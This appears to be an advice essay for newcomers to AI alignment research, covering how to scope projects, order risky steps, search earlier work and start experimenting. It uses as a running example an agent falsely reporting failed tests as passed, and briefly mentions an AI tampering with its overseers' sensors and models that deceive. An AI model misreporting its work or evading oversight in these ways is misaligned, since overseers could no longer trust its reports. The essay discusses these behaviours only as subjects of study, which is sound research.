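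A mentor can ask whether a company that cared only about selling a better model would run the same study. If it would, the newcomer needs to explain what her version adds. She can also run her measure on five models whose general abilities are well known, and compare its ranking of them with their ranking by general ability. If the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours, Spearman's ρ is 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible rankings match at least that closely, so she should suspect that she is measuring general ability, though five models are too few to settle it.

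### From four links to a one-week experiment

A newcomer can examine her theory of change more easily if she writes it as four claims:

1. **Finding:** the experiment will show something that people don't already know.
2. **Transfer:** the finding will also hold for the systems and situations in her threat model.
3. **Use:** a particular person or organisation will act differently because of it.
4. **Effect:** that action will make the harm less likely.

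The newcomer with the honest overseer had observed only an effect. The newcomer with the TruthfulQA result had a finding, but she couldn't explain how it would transfer to a model with an incentive to lie.

The honest-overseer project becomes more manageable with a specific threat model. Suppose a company has AI agents run its safety tests, an agent reports a failed test as passed, and the company releases a dangerous model. The newcomer might write:

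- **Finding:** current models sometimes report a failed test as passed when the user is clearly hoping for success.
- **Transfer:** they also do this in long, realistic jobs.
- **Use:** companies that see the evidence will have someone else check their agents' reports.
- **Effect:** the check will catch false reports before a release.

Next, she identifies the claim she is least sure of. If that claim is about how the result would be used, she should email someone who runs such tests before she writes any code. In this case, she is least sure of the finding, because she has never seen a model do this.

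She then narrows the question until one experiment of a week or less could answer part of it. "Can we guarantee that AI systems are honest?" becomes "Do agents report their own test results honestly?" That is still too broad, so she limits it to one model and one kind of pressure. She ends up with 40 short coding tasks, each with one test that always fails. In one version of the instructions, the user asks for a report. In the other, the user adds that they really need everything to pass. She can run both versions and read all 80 transcripts within the week.

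If the model gives a false report in 12 of the 40 hopeful versions and 2 of the neutral ones, she has a reason to continue. If it never does, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, but she knows the behaviour isn't common in tasks like these and can try longer ones or change the question. Either result affects what she does next. If a newcomer would do the same thing whatever the result, she has scoped the question badly.

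Cutting can also remove the connection to safety, so she should reread the four claims after each cut. For example, she could more easily measure how accurately models summarize test logs, but that would turn her study of dishonesty into a study of reading comprehension. A model could write a bad summary because it misread the log, and better models would make fewer such mistakes.

One commenter on *7 traps* doubted that researchers need to keep an ultimate goal in mind, because new fields have often advanced through scattered work by people who weren't thinking about one. That may be true of a field as a whole, but it helps less when a newcomer is choosing between two projects, and writing four sentences takes ten minutes. The sentences don't all have to be convincing, as long as the newcomer can see which of them the project would test.

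### Which risky step to take first

Suppose the one-week experiment works and the newcomer plans a full study with three more steps, all of which must succeed. Building a large set of realistic tasks would take 10 days, with a 10% risk of failure. Making an automatic grader that agrees with her own reading of the transcripts would take 5 days, with a 20% risk. Checking whether another developer's model behaves the same way would take 2 days with the tasks she already has, and she puts the risk at 50%. If that model behaved differently, she would drop the study.

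It is tempting to start with the tasks, since that is the largest job and the one most likely to succeed. But if she stops at the first failure, the expected length of the project is

t₁ + (1 − p₁)t₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)t₃,

where *t* is the number of days a step takes, *p* is its probability of failure, and the small numbers give the order. Starting with the 10-day step and ending with the 2-day step gives

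10 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 15.9 days.

In the opposite order, the project takes

2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.5 days.

She finds the best order by dividing each step's days by its probability of failure and starting with the lowest ratio. The ratios are 2/0.5 = 4, 5/0.2 = 25 and 10/0.1 = 100. If two neighbouring steps, A and B, take t_A and t_B days and fail with probabilities p_A and p_B, doing A first takes an expected t_A + (1 − p_A)t_B days, and doing B first takes t_B + (1 − p_B)t_A. The first sum is smaller exactly when t_A/p_A is less than t_B/p_B. Swapping the two doesn't affect any other step, so any plan that isn't sorted by this ratio can be improved by a swap.

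The study has a 36% chance of passing all three steps, in which case it takes 17 days in either order. The better order saves time only when the study fails. A failed study takes 3.7 days on average in that order, compared with 15.3 in the reverse order.

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, similarly advises starting with the task that yields the most information per unit of time. One of his two ways to estimate this uses the time a researcher can expect to save by finding a failure early. For two tasks, this method is equivalent to the ratio above. Steinhardt thought that with more tasks it would require comparing every possible order, but sorting by the ratio avoids that.

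His other method assumes that a failure can come to light at any moment during a task. The failure rate is then

λ = −ln(1 − p) / t,

and the researcher starts with the highest rate. The newcomer's steps have rates of about 0.35, 0.045 and 0.011 per day, which gives the same order as before. The methods can disagree when two tasks are close. In one of Steinhardt's examples, a 30-minute task has a 10% risk and a 4-hour task has a 60% risk. If failures show only at the end, the short task should come first, because it saves an expected 24 minutes against 18. If they can show at any time, the long task has a slightly higher failure rate and should come first.

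A newcomer can't estimate her risks precisely (Steinhardt says his own example numbers are made up), but she often doesn't need to. The 2-day step should stay first unless its risk is below 8%, so her guess of 50% could be badly wrong without changing the plan.

The newcomer may gain more by making the steps smaller. Steinhardt recommends checking quickly whether each part is feasible before completing any of them. She could write ten realistic tasks in a day to find out whether she can write three hundred. She could also grade the first transcripts by hand, to simulate having a perfect grader. If the results are uninteresting even then, she needn't build the real grader.

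A newcomer should decide beforehand what will count as failure. Steinhardt warns that one failed attempt rules out only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea, so a researcher should ask why it failed and whether other versions would fail for the same reason. He says he made little progress for over a year before working this way, then finished a project about every four months. He adds that other changes helped too, so his experience is weak evidence for the method, though the arithmetic behind the method doesn't depend on it.

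### Hard problems or modest first projects

johnswentworth might see all this cutting as the way newcomers go wrong. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he describes an imaginary researcher called Carol, who is also working on eliciting latent knowledge. She realizes that a system could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, so they would never learn that anything was wrong. For a moment she wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. She sees nowhere to start, so she returns to an easier problem and later finds a reason for doing so, such as that future AI systems will solve the hard version.

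Nate Soares gives another example of what these critics mean by a hard part. He expects that at some point an AI system's capabilities will extend far beyond its training but its alignment won't. If he is right, many experiments on current models are weakest in assuming that their results will carry over to more capable systems, and more careful measurement won't fix that.

The post takes as given that most alignment research avoids the hard parts and speculates about why. Its explanation is difficult to refute because any reason for simplifying a problem can count as a rationalization. A later review replied that much of what the post criticizes is sensible prioritization of tractable problems, and that the post gets the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows wrong. Another reviewer found the description of Carol insightful but thought that people with well-developed curiosity and taste can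 do great alignment work without aiming directly at the central problem.

As yams and colleagues found, funders prefer existing lines of work, such as those in their own calls for proposals or MATS mentors' agendas. An existing agenda also comes with people who can tell whether a result is any good, and a newcomer needs that feedback more than an experienced researcher does. The feedback is valuable even if, as johnswentworth could argue, the funders' preference is more evidence that the field rewards easy work. *a note about differential technological development* suggests another reason to start with observing current models, which many people can do at the same time, while conceptual work may have to proceed one step after another. A newcomer can therefore contribute to observing models fairly soon, but may need years to contribute to conceptual work.

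Neel Nanda advises beginners to borrow their early ideas and not to worry yet about how good they are, because the aim at that stage is to learn. After a few mini-projects, he suggests working in sprints of one to two weeks, reviewing each one and changing projects unless the current one is going very well. johnswentworth thinks people mature more slowly when they concentrate on the technical details of one approach and rarely ask whether it is the right one. His view hardly conflicts with Nanda's advice if a beginner puts off judging ideas for a month, but it does if the beginner keeps doing so for two years.

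Nanda's advice suits people who have never taken an experiment from question to result. They can skip the four links for a three-day project, which will teach them something even if it has no bearing on safety. They should start writing the links down when they consider a project longer than a couple of weeks.

Someone who needs a grant or a job within the year should usually work within an existing agenda that funders support, avoiding those whose leading researchers have moved on. She can still choose and narrow her own question within that agenda. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. If a newcomer keeps the early versions of her question and her reasons for narrowing each one, she can show a future employer some evidence that she works independently.

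The advice to tackle the hard parts is for fewer people than its tone suggests. johnswentworth thinks it takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of someone with a physics PhD, though not the degree itself. tsvibt says his guide isn't for people who mainly want a job, and warns that work on the hard parts attracts less funding, mentorship and collaboration. He advises people who try it to keep the option of turning back, and not to feel bad if they decide it demands too much. A newcomer with years of technical training, a secure income and a few colleagues who will criticize her ideas is in a good position to try.

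Her progress will be harder to see than Bob's, so she needs a different way to judge it. Every three months, she could write down which approaches she has ruled out and why each had to fail. Alice had no results when she left her problem, but she could have written an account like that.

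## Checking what has already been done

A newcomer who has narrowed her question to one she can answer should next check whether somebody has already answered it. Good researchers miss earlier work too. As a graduate student, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney spent some time on one of Paul Erdős's problems, and eventually found a published solution in a paper with the vague title "On a problem of P. Erdős". The story appears in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reports on using OpenAI's model for research.

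### Why newcomers repeat known work

Two communities study how language models work internally, and for years they hardly read each other's work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the split. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016. A few years later, people worried about catastrophic AI risk took up similar work under the name mechanistic interpretability. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would advance dangerous capabilities. Many academics didn't know this second community existed.

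Reading lists make the problem worse. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who finishes one may think the field started then. Casper (2023) writes in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* that he often heard people in AI safety advise juniors to start projects instead of concentrating on the literature. He also heard them refer a little dismissively to work from outside AI safety as "traditional interpretability". A newcomer who picks up that attitude may see no reason to search outside the forums.

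### Superposition, patching and probes

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes interpretability harder. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues called such neurons "polysemantic" and also used the term "superposition". Casper points out that Bengio and colleagues had studied the "entanglement" of neurons in 2012, and that Arora and colleagues had used both "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe the representations of words in 2016. In 1989 Thorpe studied how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which he called "distributed coding". Casper thinks Olah's group knew about the entanglement research but said too little about it. A newcomer who searches only for "superposition" will miss a literature large enough to have its own survey.

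One commenter strongly objected to Casper's post, arguing that reframing old ideas can be valuable. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive, but thought that in this case the new vocabulary had confused people and isolated them from earlier work. It is hard to say how much effort this wasted, because somebody would have to identify experiments that researchers would have skipped if they had known the older papers.

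In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide to the field attributed the technique to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found that two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Someone who takes the 2022 paper as the origin and reads only what came after it will miss two years of work.

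By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many badly designed probing experiments seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a probe's high accuracy might reveal little about the model. In 2022 Burns and colleagues presented "contrast-consistent search", a way to predict from a model's activations when it would say something dishonest. Casper found the approach promising, but would have called it contrastive probing, and complained that the paper didn't engage with the probing literature. If the newcomer with the jailbreak probe learned about probing only from papers like this one, she might not know to try her probe on a randomly initialised model, which she could have learned by searching for "probing classifiers".

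Some apparent matches between alignment research and earlier work are only partial. Casper calls detecting deception almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and triggered by a particular cue. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a deceptive model needn't behave very differently from an honest one, and that what counts as deception depends on how the model reasons. Another commenter drew a parallel between finite factored sets, a theory of causality from the alignment community, and academic research on causal variables. When asked for the page where academics had covered the theory, the commenter explained that the academics were working on the same question with a different approach. A newcomer who finds an older paper on her question should check whether it also contains her answer.

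The two communities have grown closer since Casper wrote. By 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe saw established NLP researchers speaking at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and safety researchers submitting to the large machine learning conferences, though rarely to the specialised NLP ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review published in a peer-reviewed machine learning journal in September 2025, brought together researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind with academics, including Casper. Established researchers now have less excuse for missing each other's work, but a newcomer may still be using a tutorial that covers work only from 2021 onward.

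### A search of about two hours

The table shows how she could divide the time, taking as an example her earlier question of whether a probe fitted on three kinds of jailbreak detects harmful requests that use a fourth.

| Minutes | Step | In the probe project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Split the idea into separate claims | Probes can detect harmful requests. They still work on a kind of jailbreak they weren't fitted on |
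| 15 | Restate it in three vocabularies | Safety: "misuse monitoring". NLP: "probing classifiers". General machine learning: "domain generalization" |
| 30 | Search by method, then by finding | "Linear probe jailbreak", then "detector fails on unseen attacks" |
| 25 | Follow citations in both directions | The reference list of the closest paper, and the papers that cite it |
| 30 | Ask a language model with search, and check what it returns | Describe the experiment in plain words, without its usual name |
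| 10 | Write one sentence on what would be new | See below |

She splits the idea first because few papers are new in every part. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) collects 160 ICLR submissions for which a reviewer said that earlier work had already established one of the contributions. ICLR still accepted 62 of them. If others have already shown that probes detect harmful requests, she can cite them and keep her question about the fourth jailbreak.

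General machine learning terms are the easiest to forget and may be the most useful here. "Domain generalization" means training on several kinds of data and testing on a kind the model hasn't seen, which is her design. To find such terms, she can ask what someone who had never heard of AI safety would call the experiment. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a similar routine for biology. An AI agent splits a question into the intervention, its target, the measured outcome and the organism, and combines synonyms for the first two. Pairing three names for her method with three for disguised requests would give her nine searches. The agent also searches by meaning, to catch papers that use unusual terms.

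A newcomer who searches for papers by their findings should also search for the opposite result. Researchers whose probe failed on new attacks probably didn't use the word "generalises" in their title.

A paper's reference list leads to older work, and the list of papers that cite it leads to newer work, including any that found a mistake. The list of citing papers can be long; one of the Erdős problems in Bubeck and colleagues' collection comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations. A newcomer should search such a list for her own terms instead of reading all of it.

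The final sentence might be: "Earlier papers tested probes on new wordings of familiar jailbreaks, but I will test a probe on a kind of jailbreak that wasn't in its training data, where it may fail because it learned to detect the disguises used in the familiar ones." The part after "because" matters most, since if she can't say why her result might differ from the earlier ones, she is probably planning a replication.

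### How well AI tools find earlier work

For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals and papers written by AI systems. The experts judged that 36% copied an existing method or borrowed heavily from a few papers without credit. Researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed this for 24% of the 50. One proposal had renamed a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph", and reviewers in an earlier study had not noticed. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume plagiarism, which may have made them too strict, and in four cases the source's authors lowered a score by at least two points on a five-point scale. Even so, a newcomer who gets her idea from a language model should search more carefully than usual.

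The pair also had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers, then tested whether two models could detect the plagiarism.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The disguised version and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The disguised version and an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The disguised version alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when they were given the original, so most of their failures came from not finding the original. GPT-4o scored better without any tools, probably because it wrote the copies. On a smaller set of 36, the academic search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism service Turnitin caught none.

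These are models from 2024. In the newer study, Liu and colleagues built a tool that compares proposals with earlier papers claim by claim. It caught 97% of disguised papers and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of ideas that researchers later pursued. But the original was always in a pool of at most 20 papers, so the tool hardly had to search. Liu and colleagues also audited seven existing checks, and those that caught the most copies tended to reject the most good ideas. A model calling a project "not novel" isn't enough reason for a newcomer to drop it. It is better to ask which paper covers which claim, and read that paper.

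Finding the papers is still difficult. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found about 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic, and none of three newer agents tested later found more than 25%. However, a newcomer needs only the few papers closest to her question.

GPT-5 did much better on a narrower task. Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave it Erdős problems that a website listed as open, and it found published solutions to ten. One was in a brief comment between two theorems. Another followed from a paper that mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. These results come from a collection that OpenAI staff helped to write, and we can't tell from ten successes how many solutions the model missed. Mathematicians can also state exactly what they are looking for, which is harder with a question about how models behave. Olson (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough'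 Is a Sobering Reality Check* that an OpenAI vice-president wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, and later deleted the post.

Nobody can yet rank the tools with confidence. *OpenNovelty* (2026) points out that the field lacks an agreed set of judgements about which papers are relevant to which idea.

A model may also invent references. Sawhney and Sellke never saw GPT-5 do so, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of 13 models in which the share of invented citations ranged from 14% to 95%. In another test it describes, models suggested references for machine learning papers, and the real ones were cited much more often than the ones the papers actually used. A model may therefore leave out an obscure paper containing a newcomer's exact experiment. *HalluCitation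 Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three NLP conferences in 2024 and 2025, so reviewers can't be relied on to catch invented references. The newcomer should open every paper the model returns, check its title and authors, and copy out the sentence that supports the model's claim.

### What an empty search is worth

Bubeck and colleagues call a failed search a "soft certificate" that no solution has been published. Its value depends on how good the search was. Suppose the chance that somebody has already done the experiment is *p*, and the search would find it with probability *r*. If she finds nothing, the chance that it exists anyway is

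p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

If *p* is 40% and *r* is 70%, the chance falls to 17%. If *r* is only 25%, the chance falls only to 33%, so she has learned little. She can raise *r* with little effort by sending her one sentence to a researcher in the neighbouring field and asking what it reminds them of.

### Repeating work on purpose

A newcomer who deliberately repeats a published experiment knows what result to expect. If she gets a different one, either she has made a mistake or the finding doesn't hold for her model, and she can investigate which. Someone who repeats the experiment unknowingly has nothing to compare her result with. She may also make errors that others have already corrected, and present a known result as new.

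Newcomers can test themselves by reading a paper's question and method, writing down the results they expect and the experiment they would run next, and then reading the rest. Sébastien Bubeck tested GPT-5 in a similar way. He gave it the first version of a mathematics paper, which proved a result for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* is a constant of the problem. Because the second version had already raised the limit to 1.75/*L*, Bubeck could see how far GPT-5's limit of 1.5/*L* fell short.

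Replicating a paper can be useful to other people as well as to the newcomer, especially when the original used models that are now several years old. A newcomer who does this should name the original in the first paragraph of her write-up and say what she changed. Before a three-day mini-project, ten minutes of searching is enough, because accidentally repeating earlier work wastes little time and teaches the same skills.

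### Whether reading narrows a newcomer's ideas

A newcomer might prefer not to search at all, because other people's framings are hard to ignore. *7 traps* counts it as a mistake to think one must be up to date on the literature before contributing ideas. But one commenter on Casper's post argued that if hundreds of researchers are working on the same question, a newcomer who doesn't know their work is unlikely to have an insight they lack.

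She can avoid much of the conflict by writing her idea down before she searches, and by searching for work on one question instead of mastering a field. Two hours of looking for a particular result probably won't make her think like everyone else, whereas months of general reading might well do so and would keep her from running experiments. Asking a language model for ideas may be riskier. Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles of AI-written proposals with those of human papers on the same topics, and the AI titles varied only about three quarters as much. Titles are a crude measure of ideas, but the difference is a reason to do the first thinking alone and use the model to find papers.

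After the search, the newcomer can compare her plan with the page she wrote beforehand and give a reason for each change. She should keep the changes she made because of someone's result. If she changed something only because other papers describe the problem differently, she can still test her own version.

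## Moving from reading to running experiments

A newcomer who knows which papers are closest to her question can easily spend another month reading them before she runs an experiment. This is probably the best-known gap among people new to alignment research. Lawrence Chan described it at the end of 2022 in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, after talking to MATS fellows and other young people who had come to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI safety. Typically, they had read a few machine learning papers and somewhat more forum posts, and were trying to combine several recent ideas into one ambitious project.

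### Two opposite errors

Chan thinks new researchers tend to make one of two mistakes. Some form a big hypothesis from a few papers their friends are excited about, then plan for months before discovering that the parts they meant to use don't work nearly as well as they expected. He associates this mistake with readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Others stop looking for explanations. They accept whatever an experiment shows, even if it makes no sense, and look for small improvements more or less by trial and error. He sees this more among academic and industry researchers, and admits he has made both mistakes.

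Writing code counts as contact with reality only if the result could show that an idea is wrong. Theoretical work can count too, if the ideas are formal enough for the researcher to prove new and non-trivial theorems about them. Chan credits Michael Dennis with the remark that researchers can then use the theory to correct their own thinking, whereas before they could only correct the theory.

He gives four reasons for testing early. A newcomer's idea may be bad, because she doesn't know all the key results yet and experienced people have never written down much of what they know. Other people's claims may be wrong, or may hold only in the setting they tested. A method from a sound paper may still fail if the paper omits an assumption or a detail of the code. Finally, a small example makes an idea easier to explain, which helps when a newcomer and her adviser are using the same word for different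 things without noticing.

Unreliable methods are especially costly in a project that combines several of them, so Chan recommends reproducing each one separately before putting them together.

### Why people put off testing

Newcomers often cling to a bad idea because they fear they won't have another. In late 2016 and early 2017, Chan spent a month on neural networks that processed sentences as trees, because language seemed tree-shaped to him and he had no other machine learning ideas. He spent most of that month on software problems, and the approach turned out to be the wrong way to model language. He thinks he would have noticed much sooner if he had trained a tiny model on a small invented task where such a network should do better.

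Newcomers also trust published work too much, particularly if its authors are famous. At the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, Chan worked on a system that would choose which questions to ask people about their values. It relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to estimate their own uncertainty. Well-known professors had published impressive results with these networks, but after several months Chan's project had produced nothing. An engineer at the centre later found that many of these algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions, a test Chan could have run at the start.

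In his view, the biggest cause of delay is an aversion to tedious work such as cleaning data, which is less fun than discussing new ideas. He put off the experiments in another project for a month and a half. When a conference rejected one of his papers explicitly because it lacked a study with human participants, he dropped the paper instead of running one, though he adds that this was during the pandemic and he was generally gloomy. After doing more of this kind of work, he realized that he had overestimated how unpleasant it would be.

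Chan wrote the post in about three hours, and it is easy in hindsight to pick the test that would have saved months. But the tests he names were small enough that they were worth running even if one expected them to succeed.

Chan suggests testing ideas sooner by finding the smallest case in which an idea should work and using stand-ins for difficult parts that aren't the main source of doubt. For example, someone designing a debate procedure for two language models could first have two people play the models. If people can't make the procedure work, there is little point in building the system. Good collaborators helped Chan most, because it's much easier to think of an obvious test for somebody else's idea than for one's own. After a comment from Scott Emmons, he added a warning against stopping at toy examples.

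### Whether the advice is out of date

In December 2024, Chan reviewed his post and wrote that he still thought the advice was right but wouldn't actively recommend the post any more. The AI safety community had become much more empirical, and as models improved, people could run experiments on many questions that had been conceptual in 2022. Testing models for dangerous capabilities had become a major area of work, which a beginner can start by pasting in a prompt. Anthropic had become the field's central employer, and people knew that junior applicants had to produce machine learning results quickly. Others, including Nanda and Perez, had published similar advice. If he rewrote the post, Chan would add that most researchers need small, concrete results to stay motivated.

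He was judging the community's attitude and didn't count how many newcomers still read for months. In September 2025, Nanda still called it a common mistake to read as many papers as possible before writing any code. Nanda saw it among "academic types", whom Chan had thought more likely to make the opposite mistake.

Some recent statements suggest that newcomers now need more help with thinking than with getting started. In *My most common research advice* (2026), Chan tells junior collaborators to do quick sanity checks, be precise and ask "why?" once more, advice that applies once they have results. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. Commenting on those interviews, MATS added that labs want Iterators who are also Connectors, or at least have "extreme research taste", because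 they expect AI to replace much of what Iterators do. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt complains that people who say they want to help with technical safety mostly neglect the important parts of the problem.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is a project on how AI could go wrong and what would help. A few of the experts interviewed for it disagreed with its goal because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of impact.

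This evidence doesn't show which gap is larger. Employers were predicting what they will need rather than describing what newcomers lack today, and tsvibt was objecting to people's choice of problems. Still, there are reasons to expect more experiments run without much thought. A fellow who has ten weeks to produce a paper will run experiments, but may never find time to ask whether they bear on her threat model. With a coding agent, she can also make thirty plots in a day without first predicting what any of them will show.

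A newcomer can find out which problem she has by looking at her last five experiments. For each one, she should be able to say what she expected and which explanation the result made less likely. If she hasn't run five experiments, she should read less. If she has run them but can't say both things, she should spend ten minutes writing down what she expects before the next one.

### Why reading feels productive

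People's sense of how much they have learned is a poor guide to how much they actually have. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in introductory university physics to either a polished lecture or a class in which they worked on problems. Both groups covered the same material with the same handouts. The students who worked on problems learned more but felt that they had learned less. According to TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, the groups swapped methods for the next topic, and the researchers repeated the study the following semester.

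The researchers concluded that students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (Kirk-Johnson et al., 2019) tested a similar explanation of why people choose less effective ways to study. In follow-up interviews described in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, some of the physics students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. A newcomer running her first experiments could make the same complaints with better reason, since she may have no instructor at all.

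Evidence from other studies is mixed on how common this illusion is. In a survey described in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in a randomized trial described in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students already had degrees and a year of medical school, and the researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. If so, the illusion may be weaker in a newcomer with a doctorate than in an undergraduate.

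The evidence that active classes teach more is much larger. Freeman, Eddy and colleagues (2014), in *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics*, combined 225 studies of undergraduate courses. For exams and similar tests, they calculated

effect size = (average score in active classes − average score in lectures) / standard deviation.

The average effect was 0.47, enough to move a student from the middle of a lecture class to the 68th percentile. In the active courses, 21.8% of students failed, compared with 33.8% in the lecture courses. The effect was about the same, at 0.51, in the 16 experiments that assigned students at random or had them switch between methods.

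Critics object that "active learning" covered anything from an occasional group exercise to a course without lectures. *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures* examined one well-defined method and found a smaller effect on scores, 0.29, but nearly the same reduction in failures. *Use of a specific set of learner-centered evidence-based teaching practices* adds that the original studies often gave little detail about what the students had done.

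These results don't carry over directly to someone learning research. Freeman and colleagues studied only what happened in class, which excluded laboratory work, and they compared activities with lectures, not with reading. The Hechinger Report describes a closer comparison, in which the learning researcher Ken Koedinger analyzed four online courses, one of them in computer science, and found that exercises were about six times as effective as reading. However, the students chose how much of each to do, and keen students may do more exercises.

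Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, came closest to testing the choice a newcomer faces. They randomly assigned tutorial groups to one of two research methods workshops. In one, students took part in an experiment and analysed the data they had produced. In the other, an instructor described the experiment and gave students data to analyse. Students who took part in the experiment knew more and felt more confident afterwards, but weren't more satisfied. Only 39 students filled in the questionnaire, and it covered a single workshop.

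All these studies tested whether students had learned something their teachers already knew. They therefore give newcomers a good reason to prefer coding tutorials to papers and recorded talks, but a much weaker reason to prefer open-ended experiments to tutorials. The case for open-ended experiments rests mainly on the experience of people like Chan and Nanda, and on the lack of tutorials that give practice at choosing a question or deciding when to abandon one.

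### A month of basics, then research

Nanda's plan for newcomers to interpretability has three stages. In the first, which should last at most a month, they learn just enough to run experiments. They build a small language model from scratch, learn to use one interpretability library, and practise a few core techniques such as probes and activation patching. They skim many papers and read at least one thoroughly. To check that they understand a technique, they explain it to a friend or a language model. They may look up the code as often as they like.

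Nanda counts a month as about 200 working hours. A newcomer who can spare ten hours a week would need 20 weeks. The physics graduate in the earlier example spent about 20 hours a week, so over eight months he would have worked roughly 700 hours, more than three times the time set out in the plan. Nanda warns that nobody should expect to feel finished at the end of this stage.

In the second stage, newcomers spend two to four weeks on mini-projects. Some should test a specific hypothesis, for example by repeating a published experiment on refusals with a newer model. Others should start from something odd and try to explain it. Nanda suggests, for example, taking a model trained to keep a word secret and trying as many ways as possible to find the word. He advises against projects that need a lot of computing power, since a beginner learns little while waiting for results.

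In the third stage, newcomers work in sprints of one to two weeks and expand the best ones into full projects. They also begin to practise choosing their own questions and writing up their results. Nanda leaves these skills until last because he orders skills from fastest feedback to slowest. The last column of the table below shows roughly how many attempts fit into four 40-hour weeks, assuming each attempt in the first row takes two hours.

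| Time to feedback | Skills | Attempts in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging an experiment; interpreting one result | 80 |
| Days | Understanding the main concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | 20 or fewer |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding when to drop a project; recognising a bad idea before working on it | 4 or fewer |
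| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | 1 at most |

A newcomer who starts with the bottom row may therefore work for a year and receive only a few useful corrections. But someone who spends too long on the top row may become very efficient at experiments that don't matter, a habit *The Field of AI Alignment* criticizes.

The plan comes from Nanda's experience as a mentor, and nobody seems to have compared it with a longer period of study. He wrote it for interpretability, where experiments are cheap and fast. A newcomer studying how models behave over long tasks will wait longer for each result. A newcomer to conceptual research can keep the same order but replace the mini-projects with short arguments or proofs that a colleague tries to find flaws in within a day or two.

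### Building a steering vector

One of Nanda's exercises for the first stage takes a newcomer from an idea to a measurement in about an afternoon. The aim is to make GPT-2 Small write more cheerfully by using a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behavior. GPT-2 Small is a language model from 2019 that continues whatever text it receives and runs on an ordinary laptop.

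GPT-2 Small has 12 layers. Between layers, the model holds 768 numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. The newcomer then works through five steps:

1. She asks a newer language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and reads them all.
2. She runs GPT-2 Small on each prompt and saves the residual stream after layer 6. She leaves out the first token, whose activations are often unusually large and would distort the average, and averages over the others.
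3. She averages the 32 happy results and the 32 sad results, and subtracts one from the other: *v* = happy average − sad average.
4. She gives the model 40 neutral openings, such as "When I got home, I". While it writes, she replaces each activation *a* after layer 6 with *a* + *c* · *v*, where *c* sets the strength. At *c* = 0 the model is unchanged.
5. She asks the newer model to rate the happiness of each continuation from 1 to 10, without telling it which value of *c* she used.

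Before she looks at any ratings, she writes down what she expects, perhaps that happiness will rise with *c* until the text becomes incoherent. For comparison, she repeats the last two steps with a random vector of the same length. With four strengths for each vector and one unsteered run, she has 9 × 40 = 360 continuations to rate. The table shows invented but plausible results.

| Strength *c* | Average happiness, happy-minus-sad vector | Average happiness, random vector | Readable continuations with the happy-minus-sad vector |
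|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 38 of 40 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 40 of 40 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 40 of 40 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 37 of 40 |
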